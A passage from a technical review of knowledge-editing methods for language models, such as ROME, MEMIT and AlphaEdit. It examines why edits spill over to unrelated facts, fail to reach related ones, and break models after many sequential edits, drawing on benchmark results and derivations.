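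A simpler explanation is how the names are spelled. Both surnames end in "ovsky", Trabaud and Rambaud end in "aud", and both operating systems end in ".1". All seven pairs with a coefficient of 1.00 seem to share their last token. In GPT-J, the attention block and the MLP of a layer work in parallel on the same input, so the first MLP receives only the current token, with nothing from the rest of the name. Two names with the same last token therefore have exactly the same key, and p has to be 1.

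This would also explain why the next-highest coefficient in GPT-J, for Windows 2000 and the Honda S2000, is only 0.13. Their last tokens are probably similar but not identical, because many tokenisers use a different token for a number when it follows a space. In GPT-2, attention runs before the MLP and can add information about earlier tokens, so the same pairs overlap slightly less than completely.

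If this explanation is right, limited capacity doesn't cause the most striking overlaps. A model with the same design and a thousand times as many weights would still have identical first-layer keys for Mayakovsky and Bukovsky. These overlaps also matter little for ordinary edits, because ROME and MEMIT usually change later layers, where the keys contain information about the whole name. Hu and colleagues note that later layers also have overlapping pairs, but their published lists cover only the first layer.

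In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence that related meanings can cause overlap. They searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for keys close to those of CounterFact subjects in LLaMA-2, excluding text that contained the same subject token. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists that ended in "Kobe". The two names have different last tokens, so the overlap presumably reflects what the two basketball players have in common.

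Yan and colleagues also found that keys for the same subject are often too far apart. Rephrasing the subject's name usually reduced the key's similarity to below 0.4, on a scale where the original key scores 1. An edit to "Slovenia" then applies less than half of its change when someone writes "Republic of Slovenia". ROME's success rate fell from 100% to 61% with rephrased names. A larger change could compensate, but it would also increase the spillover to every other key.

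### Does overlap predict which answers change?

The value for a key can shift without changing the model's answer, as long as the right answer still scores highest. ROME lowered GPT-J's locality on CounterFact from 83.0% to 78.9%, so most neighbouring facts survived a single edit. For neighbours, Meng and colleagues chose other subjects with the same answer as the edited one, such as the Louvre for the Eiffel Tower, because their keys were likely to be similar.

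If overlap causes the damage, the facts that do change should be the ones with the most similar keys. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) tested a model whose memory consists of separate groups of rows, and edited one fact by changing a single row. Other facts in the same group changed more often if their internal vectors were more similar to that of the edited fact:

| Similarity to the edited fact (cosine) | Facts that changed |
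|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | about 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 21% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50% |

Randomly chosen unrelated facts hardly changed. The pattern is clear, but an addressable memory is a special design, and similarity before whitening is not the same as p. In the same experiments, changing all 320 rows instead of one made no difference to the edit's success, but raised the share of other facts that changed from 6–30% to 78–92%.

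*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in GPT-J with five editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT. Facts that should have stayed the same were more likely to change if their keys were close to the edited key. The clearest predictor was how densely the keys of those facts were packed. This is roughly what we would expect from the formula for h, since crowded keys produce more spillover, but Huang and colleagues did not measure h.

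Huang and colleagues found a much higher overall rate of damage than on CounterFact. On average, the model's answers went from right to wrong for 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same. Many of these facts were probably about the edited subject itself, such as an athlete's nationality after an edit to their team, and so shared the edited key. Huang and colleagues stress that their results are correlations. Facts with close keys may also differ in other ways, such as being less firmly stored before the edit.

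### Is overlap the fundamental reason?

Hu and colleagues call superposition "the fundamental reason" that repeated editing fails, because any nonzero p adds a disturbance with every edit, and these disturbances accumulate. Their algebra is correct for the output of one matrix with fixed keys, where edits leave every other value exactly unchanged only if every p is zero. But small disturbances don't necessarily change the model's answers, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether reducing only the overlap would prevent the failure. When they edited GPT-J repeatedly, it gradually lost confidence in unrelated facts, as expected if overlap is the cause. Other kinds of damage, such as unusually large changes to the weights, could have the same effect.

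The disturbance to another key is p multiplied by the size of the change in value, and large changes are a realistic concern. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-2 XL gave its original answers an average probability of 0.045 on their test facts, but gave the new, false answers a probability of 0.87 after ROME edits. An edit this strong can do noticeable damage even where p is small. A less extreme new value would reduce the damage without changing the overlap between keys.

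Holmov and colleagues also found that later layers determine much of what an edit does. They trained a single mask, a fixed pattern of weights to set to zero, to undo many different edits. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, the mask zeroed 10% of the weights in the edited matrix. On facts outside the mask's training set, the model again preferred the original answer in 82% of cases. Masks for two newer models reversed 68% and 79% of ROME edits.

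Removing the same few weights undoes many different edits, which would not happen if each edit simply replaced one stored value with another. Holmov and colleagues concluded that the edits work largely by making attention in later layers focus too strongly on the edited token, which suppresses the original fact without erasing it. When they applied the mask during editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. The interference coefficient describes the vector that leaves the edited matrix but does not measure how strongly later attention will respond to it.

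The difference between storing a fact and overriding it also helps explain why *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that causal tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, the paper compared how strongly causal tracing linked the fact to a layer with how well a ROME edit worked in that layer. If edits worked by replacing the stored value, they should have worked best where tracing located the fact. But at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero.

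The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this by only 0.1 percentage points. This may be partly because ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But tracing also added little, at most 3.2 points, for other editing methods and for erasing facts instead of replacing them. Scoring locality instead of success led to the same conclusion.

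These results are consistent with the formula for p, which applies to any layer, whether or not the edited fact was stored there. But they weaken the inference that facts with overlapping keys share storage. If one layer can override what several others contribute, p measures how far the overriding signal spreads, which may differ from how closely the original facts share storage. A neighbouring fact may also survive an edit that shifts its value in one layer. For Big Ben, the rest of the model may still contribute enough towards "London" to keep the answer right.

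## Why edits miss related facts and hit unrelated ones

Crosstalk accounts for many of the unwanted changes after an edit, but it does much less to explain why related facts fail to update.

### Six tests of one edit

Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test both kinds of change. It has 2,000 facts that had recently been new to the database Wikidata, 1,000 false facts about random subjects, and 1,000 false facts about subjects with popular Wikipedia pages. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions of six types. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

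| Test | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
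| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person |

The first four test propagation, and the last two test for spillover.

Cohen and colleagues applied ROME, MEMIT and MEND to models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights. They counted only successful edits, and only questions whose original answers the model could give before the edit. Even so, average accuracy was between 38% and 66%. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting. Accuracy on logical generalisation varied widely. ROME on GPT-J reached 53.8% for random subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on a popular subject.

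The best results came from a much simpler method, which leaves the weights unchanged and states the edit in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". On LLaMA with 7 billion weights, this beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points. GPT-3 averaged between 78% and 90% with the same method, although it got only 31% on logical generalisation for popular subjects. The method may outperform ROME largely because attention can access a fact in the prompt at every layer, whereas ROME stores the fact in a single MLP matrix.

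In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA, the model gave the original, outdated answer in only 20.5% of cases. It avoided answering in 45%, with text such as "unknown", and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in the other 34.5%.

Newer models and methods have not solved the problem. The table shows results for popular subjects, in percent:

| Study | Method | Were implied facts edited too? | Logical generalisation | Relation specificity |
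|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SUIT* (2025) | MEMIT | No | 18.8 | 22.0 |
| | AlphaEdit | No | 21.0 | 59.7 |
| | SUIT | No | 25.7 | 50.0 |
| Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit* | MEMIT on Llama 3 | No | 18.6 | 38.0 |
| | MEMIT on Llama 3 | Yes | 58.7 | 41.9 |
| Huang and colleagues | MEMIT on Llama 3 | Yes | 58.3 | 43.5 |
| | JNO on Llama 3 | Yes | 72.1 | 72.4 |

AlphaEdit restricts an edit to directions that leave a sample of stored keys unaffected. JNO, which Huang and colleagues propose, computes the new values for a fact and its neighbours together and skips the few edits that seem too risky.

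Writing the implied facts into the model as well greatly improves logical generalisation. Dong and colleagues used rules found in Wikidata to list these facts, asked the model to fill in the missing names, and wrote them all into the model. Across two models and four editing methods, this raised logical generalisation from 16–24% to 56–66%. RippleEdits builds its logical tests from similar rules, so many of the questions probably test facts that the method has just written. The result therefore shows that the weights have room for the implied facts, but not that the model can derive them.

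Dong and colleagues also point out that a question in the benchmark may depend on a fact the model gets wrong, such as which city a university is in. The model can then reason correctly from the edit and still answer incorrectly. Cohen and colleagues tried to avoid this by first checking which facts the model could recall, so the problem mainly affects studies that skip that step.

### Gradient similarity and three odd failures

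Qin and colleagues looked for a measurement that predicts whether an edit will reach a related fact. They used gradients. The gradient of an answer's probability has one number for each weight, which gives the rate at which the probability would change if that weight increased slightly. Two facts with similar gradients should respond alike to a small change in the weights. For facts x and y, with questions q and answers a, the measure is

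similarity(x, y) = cos( ∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y) )

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 with ROME and MEMIT. Higher similarity went with better results on the propagation tests, with a correlation of up to 0.85. The data points formed two clusters, which the researchers attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. The gap between clusters can produce a high correlation by itself, so the relationship within each cluster may be weaker.

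The measure is closely related to overlap between keys. For one matrix and one token, the gradient is the outer product g kᵀ, where k is the key and g is the direction in which the output would have to move to make the answer more probable. The similarity of two such gradients is therefore

cos(gₓ, g_y) × cos(kₓ, k_y)

Two facts count as similar only if their keys are similar and their answers need similar pushes. This formula helps explain three odd failures that Qin and colleagues studied, though it is not part of their analysis.

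The first failure is that the edited model answers "Syria" after "is not a citizen of". The word "not" comes after "DiCaprio", so it can't change the key there, and the edit promotes "Syria" with or without it. Qin and colleagues found very high gradient similarity between facts and their negations, although their abstract associates all three failures with very low similarity. The probabilities of a fact and its negation also rose together almost linearly.

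The second failure, called over-ripple, is the model answering "Syria" when asked about DiCaprio's language. The gradient for "Syria" was much more similar to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was. Both answers are to the same question, so their keys are the same, and the difference presumably comes from the other factor, the direction of the push.

The third failure occurs across languages. Qin and colleagues edited facts in Baichuan, a model for Chinese and English, in one language and asked about them in the other. Gradient similarity was mostly near zero, and the edits rarely carried over. A name in Chinese characters has different tokens from the same name in English, so the two can have very different keys.

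The correlation disappeared on the two tests for facts that should stay the same. If gradient similarity measured shared storage in general, the facts most similar to the edited one should have been damaged most. One possible reason is that the edited answer is itself the correct response on two of the four propagation tests, aliasing and Compositionality II, but never on the tests for unchanged facts. Gradient similarity may mainly predict where the new answer will turn up. Qin and colleagues claim only a correlation, not that similarity causes propagation.

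### What overlap can carry

Huang and colleagues measured only how close the keys were, not the answers. Spillover rose with closeness, but propagation was highest at moderate closeness and could fall when keys were very close, at least where the related facts needed different answers. On average across five methods on GPT-J, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly. Both the spillover and propagation patterns are only correlations.

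There is a plausible reason for the decline at high closeness. If a matrix W returns the values v₁ and v₂ for the keys k₁ and k₂, then

W(k₁ − k₂) = v₁ − v₂

so W has to stretch the difference between the keys into the difference between the values. Keys that are 0.1 apart and need values 2 apart require a matrix that stretches this difference 20 times. Such a matrix also amplifies small errors in the key. A perceptron has a similar problem, since it can store fewer patterns when similar ones need opposite answers.

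The interference coefficient p determines how much of the edit's change in value reaches another key, but the change itself is the same for every key. For DiCaprio's citizenship, the change pushes towards "Syria". A larger p strengthens that push but doesn't add "Arabic" or "Syrian pound". Those answers can appear only if later layers derive them from "Syria" or if someone writes them into the weights separately.

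Overlap between keys therefore helps an edit spread when the related question has the same answer as the edited one, as with an alias. It does harm when the related question needs a different answer, or when the two facts are unrelated but have similar keys. It doesn't help with a fact such as Carminowe's siblings, which follows from the edit but has a separate key. Keys overlap because of similar names, contexts and meanings, which only partly match the logical relations between facts.

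Crosstalk can also turn an out-of-date answer into a wrong one, which fits the many wrong or evasive answers that Cohen and colleagues found. But removing all crosstalk would not make the model give Arabic as DiCaprio's language.

### Damage to a shared pattern

Some facts depend on each other as parts of a larger pattern, and editing one can distort the whole pattern. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, using a two-layer transformer trained on facts about 2,048 artificial entities. They arranged the entities in three unrelated circular orders, and each fact stated which entity was one to four places clockwise or anticlockwise from another.

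The model's internal vectors for the entities formed a ring that matched their circular order. The model also correctly answered 79% to 94% of questions that combined two relations in ways it had not seen in training, so it had learned more than a list of facts.

Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to replace one neighbour with an entity further round the circle. They measured the effect on facts about another circular order, which the method was supposed to protect:

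| Distance between the old and new answer | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 place | −1.9 |
| 2 places | −66.7 |
| 3 places | −75.5 |
| 4 places | −75.4 |

The ring became more distorted as the distance grew. In a separate set of edits that corrected the model's mistakes, the amount of distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in accuracy loss (r² = 0.905). Nishi and colleagues call this distortion "representation shattering" and propose it as the mechanism behind the damage.

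Crosstalk could produce the same results. A more distant answer probably needs a larger change in value, which disturbs other keys more. That disturbance might damage both the ring and the answers, without damage to one causing damage to the other. Nishi and colleagues regard their results as evidence that shattering causes the loss but do not claim to have proved it.

The damage is also unlikely to be as severe in large models, since most neighbouring facts in GPT-J survived a single ROME edit. But Nishi and colleagues found a milder version of it in Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, whose vectors for the twelve months also form a ring. They used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another. As they moved the false answers from one to three months away from the true ones, the ring became more distorted and the model's score on a general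 reasoning benchmark fell.

The ring that spread the damage from an edit probably also helped the small model answer questions it had never seen.

### Looking up the second fact in another place

Many of the facts that should change after an edit take two steps to recall. To name the currency of DiCaprio's country, a model has to find the country and then look up its currency. If an edit changes his country to Syria, the second step should look up Syria's currency.

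The edited fact may also be the second step. To answer "What is the citizenship of the lead actor in Titanic?", the model has to identify DiCaprio before it can look up his citizenship, and by then it may have passed the layer that contains the edit. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) reports that a model retrieves a directly requested fact in early MLP layers, at the subject's name, but retrieves the same fact in deeper layers, at the last token of the question, when it is the second step. An edit that makes Hartford the capital of Spain can therefore work when the question names Spain, but fail when the question only implies Spain, so the model still answers "Madrid".

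He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested this by making ROME edits at different depths in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They asked about the edited fact alone, in new words, and then asked the two-step question. The results are in percent:

| Edited layers | First step edited: fact alone | First step edited: both steps | Second step edited: fact alone | Second step edited: both steps |
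|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 |

The first-step results are hard to interpret because late edits also failed more often when the model was asked for the edited fact alone. The second-step results are better evidence. Moving the edit from layer 5 to layer 20 made the model much less reliable on the fact alone but more than doubled two-step accuracy, as we would expect if the second lookup happens late.

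Copying the edit into six layers raised two-step accuracy for second-step edits to 39.8%, but locality on CounterFact fell to 17.0%, compared with 76.3% for an edit at layer 5. He and colleagues found that the repeated edits overwhelmed other information in the residual stream.

*CaKE* (2025) also found that ROME does worse when it edits the second step. In *SUIT*'s tests, all three methods scored zero on Compositionality II, where the question never names the edited subject. But ROME averaged 37.7% on this test in Cohen and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 XL.

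In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on new facts, then tested them on two-step questions in which the edited fact was the first step. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. The fine-tuned models recalled the new fact in at least 97% of cases, and the original models recalled the second fact in at least 86%. But the fine-tuned models answered only about 30% of the two-step questions correctly. Before the edits, the models had answered 51% to 54% of the corresponding questions correctly, so some of the failure is an ordinary weakness at combining facts.

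Suppose an edit makes someone a citizen of Japan, and the question asks for the head of state of that person's country. Shi compared the vector at the end of "that person's country" with the vector the original model produces when it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence. After fine-tuning, the two were about as far apart as before. The model had learned to output the word "Japan", but the step that finds the head of state still received a vector closer to the old country. Between 25% and 56% of the wrong answers were the name of the new country, much like the answer "Syria" for DiCaprio's language.

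Shi then replaced only that vector with the original model's vector for the new country. On one version of the questions, accuracy rose from 21–28% to about 55% for Qwen2.5 and to 35–51% for the other two models. Inserting the vector for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experiment directly changed the suspected cause. The replacement also required no extra storage, so a lack of capacity can't have been the main obstacle in these cases.

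A model that writes out its reasoning may avoid part of the problem, because once it has written "Japan", it can read the name from the text in the next step.

### An edit that later steps can find

If edits miss related facts because different steps retrieve facts from different places, a model that always retrieves them from the same place should propagate edits better. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* tested this with small transformers trained on about 40,000 artificial facts. Some had a separate memory, a bank of small networks that the model accessed three times while answering. Some ran the same few layers four times in a loop. All four combinations of having or lacking these two features were tested, and each was trained five times.

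Each edit changed the first fact of a two-step question. The test counted only questions that the model had answered correctly before, and only edits that had changed the first fact itself. The table shows how often the two-step answer then changed to the right new one:

| Design | Average | Range over five training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1% | 0–3% |
| Looped layers | 13% | 4–30% |
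| Ordinary transformer with memory | 81% | 71–96% |
| Looped layers with memory | 86% | 78–92% |

For each tested fact, the looped model with memory used the same part of its memory whether the fact answered a question directly or was needed as a second step. Changing one row could therefore update the fact for both kinds of question.

The ordinary transformer may be an unfair comparison because it never learned to combine facts in new ways. It had probably memorised the two-step answers separately, so changing one fact would not affect them. The looped model without memory is a more useful comparison because it did learn to combine facts, and it propagated only 13% of edits. However, the edits changed different kinds of weights in the models with and without memory, and the four designs had different numbers of weights. The experiment also does not show that the same approach would work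 in a model trained on ordinary text.

Still, edits spread to related facts much more reliably with a memory that every step used. But facts in the same part of the memory continued to interfere with each other, as the results by similarity showed.

### When it is unclear what should change

Some apparent propagation failures may reflect disagreement about the right answer. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) compares model editing to belief revision, which concerns how a rational person should change their beliefs after learning something new. Philosophers have studied belief revision for decades without agreeing on a theory.

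An edit stating that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots doesn't determine whether both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from a third country. If an edit states that the moon is made of cheese, it is even harder to work out what else would be true. For example, the Apollo missions might have brought back cheese and reported it as rock. The right conclusions also depend on what else someone believes, and benchmarks rarely check what else the model had learned.

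RippleEdits has this problem too. If an edit makes Carminowe a sibling of Prince, the two could share either Prince's mother or Carminowe's. Cohen and colleagues' example for relation specificity keeps Prince's mother the same, but one of their rules for logical generalisation gives a person the mother of their new sibling. Dong and colleagues discuss the same ambiguity for fathers and allow both answers, which differ in who joined whose family.

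Hase and colleagues also doubt that training teaches a model to revise its beliefs. Predicting the next word in a fixed collection of text never requires the model to replace an old fact and work out the consequences. Training it in the same way for a few more steps on one new sentence may therefore only make that sentence more probable.

Researchers tested editing in an artificial world where the right response to each edit is known exactly. They trained a transformer with 83 million weights on sentences about 100,000 facts, some of which made others more likely. For example, where someone studied affected their probable occupation. A separate statistical model counted the same sentences and calculated what a rational observer should believe after each edit.

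One edit changed Grace Stone Coates's university. Her most probable occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not update it. Across all the edits that should have changed a second fact about the same person, the model learned the edited fact every time but got the second fact right in only 1% of cases. Its accuracy on facts about other people barely changed.

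The model was small and broke basic rules of logic even before the edits, so a larger one might do better. But unclear standards can't explain this failure, because the right answer was defined in every case. Limited capacity probably doesn't explain it either, because at 2 bits per weight the model could have held about 166 million bits, and 100,000 facts of 20 bits each need only 2 million.

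## What happens after hundreds or thousands of edits

A single ROME edit leaves most neighbouring facts intact, but a long series of edits can ruin a model. The edits stop working, and the model loses abilities unrelated to the edited facts.

### How soon a model breaks down

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Decoupling via Orthogonal Projection for Lifelong Editing of Large Language Models*, edited Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on a sequence of facts from ZsRE. The table shows the share of edited facts that the model still got right at the end, and its locality, both on a scale to 1:

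| Edits | ROME: edited facts | ROME: locality | MEMIT: edited facts | MEMIT: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

GPT-J broke down about as quickly.

Models can take more edits before they degrade if each change to the weights covers many facts. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) made 10,000 edits in batches of 100. With MEMIT, Llama 2 still ranked the new answer above the old one for 81% of the edited facts. Llama 3 did so for 49.7%, which is about chance, and its text had become repetitive. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) edited Llama 3 one fact at a time, and both MEMIT and the newer AlphaEdit failed within about 2,000 edits. The model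 also became much worse at judging whether a film review was positive.

A model can lose some abilities before it loses its edits. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEdit to make about 17,000 edits to Llama 3, based on real changes to Wikidata. The model still answered 63% of questions about the edited facts correctly, but its accuracy on questions that combine two facts fell from 26% to almost zero.

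### Disturbances that add up

Hu and colleagues attribute the collapse to accumulating spillover. If edit i changes its own value by δᵢ and has an interference coefficient of pᵢ with some other key, then after n edits that key's value has moved by

p₁δ₁ + p₂δ₂ + … + pₙδₙ

They conclude that the interference grows linearly with the number of edits and tends towards infinity, but this holds only if the edits keep pushing in a similar direction. If the directions are unrelated, the edits partly cancel and the total interference grows with the square root of the number of edits.

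Llama 2 has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, so a typical overlap p is at least about 1/√11,008, or 0.0095. At that minimum, 100 edits pushing in unrelated directions would cause a total disturbance of about 0.095 times the size of one edit's change. That seems far too small to ruin the model, yet MEMIT had already ruined it by then. Either the overlaps were much larger than this minimum, or the edits pushed in similar directions, or the changes themselves became very large.

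*DeltaEdit* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) measured the accumulated disturbance directly. In its notation, each edit changes the layer's output for a key k by (β·k)α, where α is the edit's influence vector and the activation vector β determines how strongly k triggers the edit. The "superimposed noise" on an edited fact is the squared length of the change that all edits together make to its value, minus the squared length of the change from its own edit. This noise is large when keys trigger the wrong edits and those edits have similar influence vectors.

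In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3, editing success declined as the noise increased, and fell sharply once the noise passed a certain level. Both noise and failures increase with the number of edits, so the noise may not be causing the failures. Stronger evidence of a causal link comes from DeltaEdit, which makes new influence vectors nearly orthogonal to earlier ones when the noise becomes too high. In the later version of the paper, *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2026), this reduced the noise and improved editing performance by 16.8% over the best competing method.

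Longer influence vectors also increase the noise, so overlapping keys may not be its main cause.

### Edits that are too strong

Gupta and colleagues found that methods of this kind give edited facts unnaturally high probabilities. Unedited Llama 3 assigned an average probability of 0.49 to the correct answers to factual questions. After an edit, the new answer had a probability of 0.77 with MEMIT and 0.99 with EMMET, a version of ROME that edits facts in batches. The search for the new value keeps raising this probability long after the new answer has become the most likely one.

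The weights in the edited matrices also grow. This is usually measured by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3, the norms of the edited matrices had doubled with AlphaEdit and grown more than tenfold with MEMIT, while those of other layers stayed the same. Larger weights produce larger outputs, so the edited layers begin to dominate the residual stream, which sums the outputs of all layers. Before editing, the MLP in layer 8 produced about 1% of the combined length of the vectors that the layers added to the stream. This share rose to 7% with AlphaEdit and nearly 40% with MEMIT. With MEMIT, the five edited layers together produced 85%, so the rest of the model had little influence.

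To test whether these two problems cause the collapse, Gupta and colleagues changed MEMIT in two ways. They stopped the search for a new value as soon as the new answer was the most probable one in every test context, and they added a penalty on the size of each change to the matrix. They call the combination ENCORE. The table shows the results for Llama 3 after 10,000 edits, in percent:

| Method | Edited facts | Reworded questions | Neighbouring facts |
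|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 |
| MEMIT with size penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 |
| ENCORE (both) | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 |

With both changes, the model also kept its original performance on six general tests, including grammar and general knowledge. This is good evidence that overly strong edits contribute to the collapse, but it doesn't rule out interference, because smaller changes also disturb other keys less.

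Even harmless edits would increase the norm somewhat, since unrelated changes add up in proportion to the square root of their number. Just before a collapse, the norm grows much faster. *AdaEdit* (Li and Chu, 2025) reports that when Llama 2 was edited with MEMIT, the norm of an edited matrix rose from 117 to 122 over the first 100 edits, but reached 6,307 by the 500th edit and 9,291 by the 1,000th.

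Such a jump suggests feedback. An editor computes each new key and value change by running the model, which earlier edits have already damaged. In a damaged model, the keys and the required value changes can both be larger, so the next edit does more damage. Liu and colleagues proved that the norm grows at most linearly under MEMIT, but only if keys and value changes stay below a fixed size. They note that near a collapse, both can grow along with the weights.

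### Editing in unused directions

AlphaEdit tries to prevent interference by changing the matrix only in directions that stored keys don't use. It works as follows:

1. Collect the keys that the layer produces for a sample of ordinary text, and find the directions in which these keys have no component. Together, these directions form the null space.
2. Construct a matrix P that keeps the part of any vector that lies in the null space and removes the rest. For every key k in the sample, Pk = 0.
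3. Find the edited key k_e and the required change in value r, as in MEMIT.
4. Compute the change to the weights from Pk_e instead of k_e. For a first edit of a single fact, the formula given by Cao and colleagues simplifies to Δ = r (Pk_e)ᵀ / (1 + |Pk_e|²).
5. In later edits, also penalise changes to the outputs for previously edited keys.

The first edit doesn't affect a protected key k, because the inner product of Pk_e with k equals that of k_e with Pk, which is zero. But the edit makes only a fraction |Pk_e|²/(1 + |Pk_e|²) of the intended change at the edited key. If most of k_e lies outside the null space, the edit will be weak unless r is large.

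Cao and colleagues confirmed that in GPT-2 XL, unrelated keys triggered AlphaEdit's changes much less than MEMIT's. AlphaEdit still failed eventually, so they turned to the influence vectors.

### What exact protection costs

Leaving many keys exactly unchanged requires larger changes to the weights. The following derivation is our own.

Consider one number in the matrix's output, which is the inner product of a row of weights with a key. We want to add a vector u to this row so that the output for the edited key k_e shifts by δ, while the outputs for n protected keys stay exactly the same. This requires

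u·k_e = δ, and u·kᵢ = 0 for every protected key kᵢ

We can split k_e into a combination of the protected keys and a remainder k⊥ orthogonal to all of them. Since u must be orthogonal to the protected keys, only the remainder contributes to the shift, so u·k⊥ = δ. The shortest u that satisfies this points along k⊥ and has length δ/|k⊥|.

Now suppose that all the keys are random, independent and of length one, with d dimensions. The protected keys take up n of these dimensions, so the squared length of k⊥ is 1 − n/d on average. In a large matrix it will nearly always be close to this average, and the length of the change is then about

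|u| = δ / √(1 − n/d)

Without protection, a change of length δ would be enough. The cost of protection is therefore:

| Load of protected keys (n/d) | Size of the change, relative to no protection |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 10 |
| 1 | Impossible |

The same factor applies to every row, and so to the whole matrix. In the earlier example with two dimensions, the keys of the Eiffel Tower and Big Ben overlapped by 0.6, so the remainder has length 0.8. Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome without affecting Big Ben therefore takes a change 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as large. If we also protect the Brandenburg Gate, no direction remains for the edit.

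Protection also increases the damage to everything outside the protected set. The output for a random unprotected key shifts in proportion to the length of u, so at a load of 0.9 it moves about 3.2 times as far as it would without protection. An editor that protects too many keys could therefore cause the kind of norm growth that Gupta and colleagues found harmful.

### Directions that are nearly unused

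Ordinary text produces far more keys than Llama 3 has neurons in an MLP layer, so a strict null space would be empty and editing would be impossible. But keys vary much more in some directions than in others, so an editor can set a low threshold and treat directions with variation below it as unused.

The protection is then only approximate. If the average squared component of the stored keys is at most ε in every direction that counts as unused, an edit of length |u| shifts the output for those keys by at most ε|u|² in mean square. A small average can still include severe damage to a rare fact. Suppose that one key in a sample of 100,000 has length one and points along some direction, and no other key has any component there. The average squared component in that direction is 0.00001, so the direction looks unused, but an edit along it could replace the rare fact entirely. This may partly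 explain the damage to specialised knowledge that *Moir* reported.

DeltaEdit uses a similar compromise for its influence vectors. When the vectors from earlier edits take up more than three quarters of the output dimensions, it stops protecting the weakest directions until only three quarters of the dimensions are protected. In Llama 3, whose layers output 4,096 numbers, this always leaves at least 1,024 dimensions for new edits. By the same reasoning as above, a random influence vector keeps about half its length when it has to fit into the remaining quarter. However, new edits can interfere with earlier ones in the directions DeltaEdit no longer protects.

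### The same edits made together

Llama 3 failed after 2,000 sequential edits. But when Liu and colleagues wrote 10,000 edits into the same model in a single batch, most of them worked and the model kept its general abilities. The collapse must therefore come from how sequential methods add edits, not from a lack of room in the weights.

When edits arrive one by one, each changes the output for keys that the editor has yet to edit. Suppose earlier edits have already moved the output for a new key by some amount. In Liu and colleagues' account, existing methods ignore this and add the full change r that the original model would have needed. Their own method subtracts what earlier edits have already done:

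W(new) = W + λ (r − (W − W₀)k) kᵀ A⁻¹

Here W₀ is the original matrix, W is the current one, and A combines the keys of the stored facts with those of all edits so far. The number λ sets how much weight the new facts get. For a single layer, this gives exactly the same matrix after each edit as making all the edits so far in one batch. The method requires keeping a copy of the original weights so that r and k always come from the unedited model.

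In a test of 10,000 single edits to Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, the method's success rate on CounterFact was 98.8% after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%, while the norm of the most affected matrix rose from 170 to 212. Locality was low throughout, at 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000, so the edits spilled over to other facts even though the model did not collapse. On ZsRE, locality fell only from 38.2% to 37.2%.

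### Why early edits can help later ones

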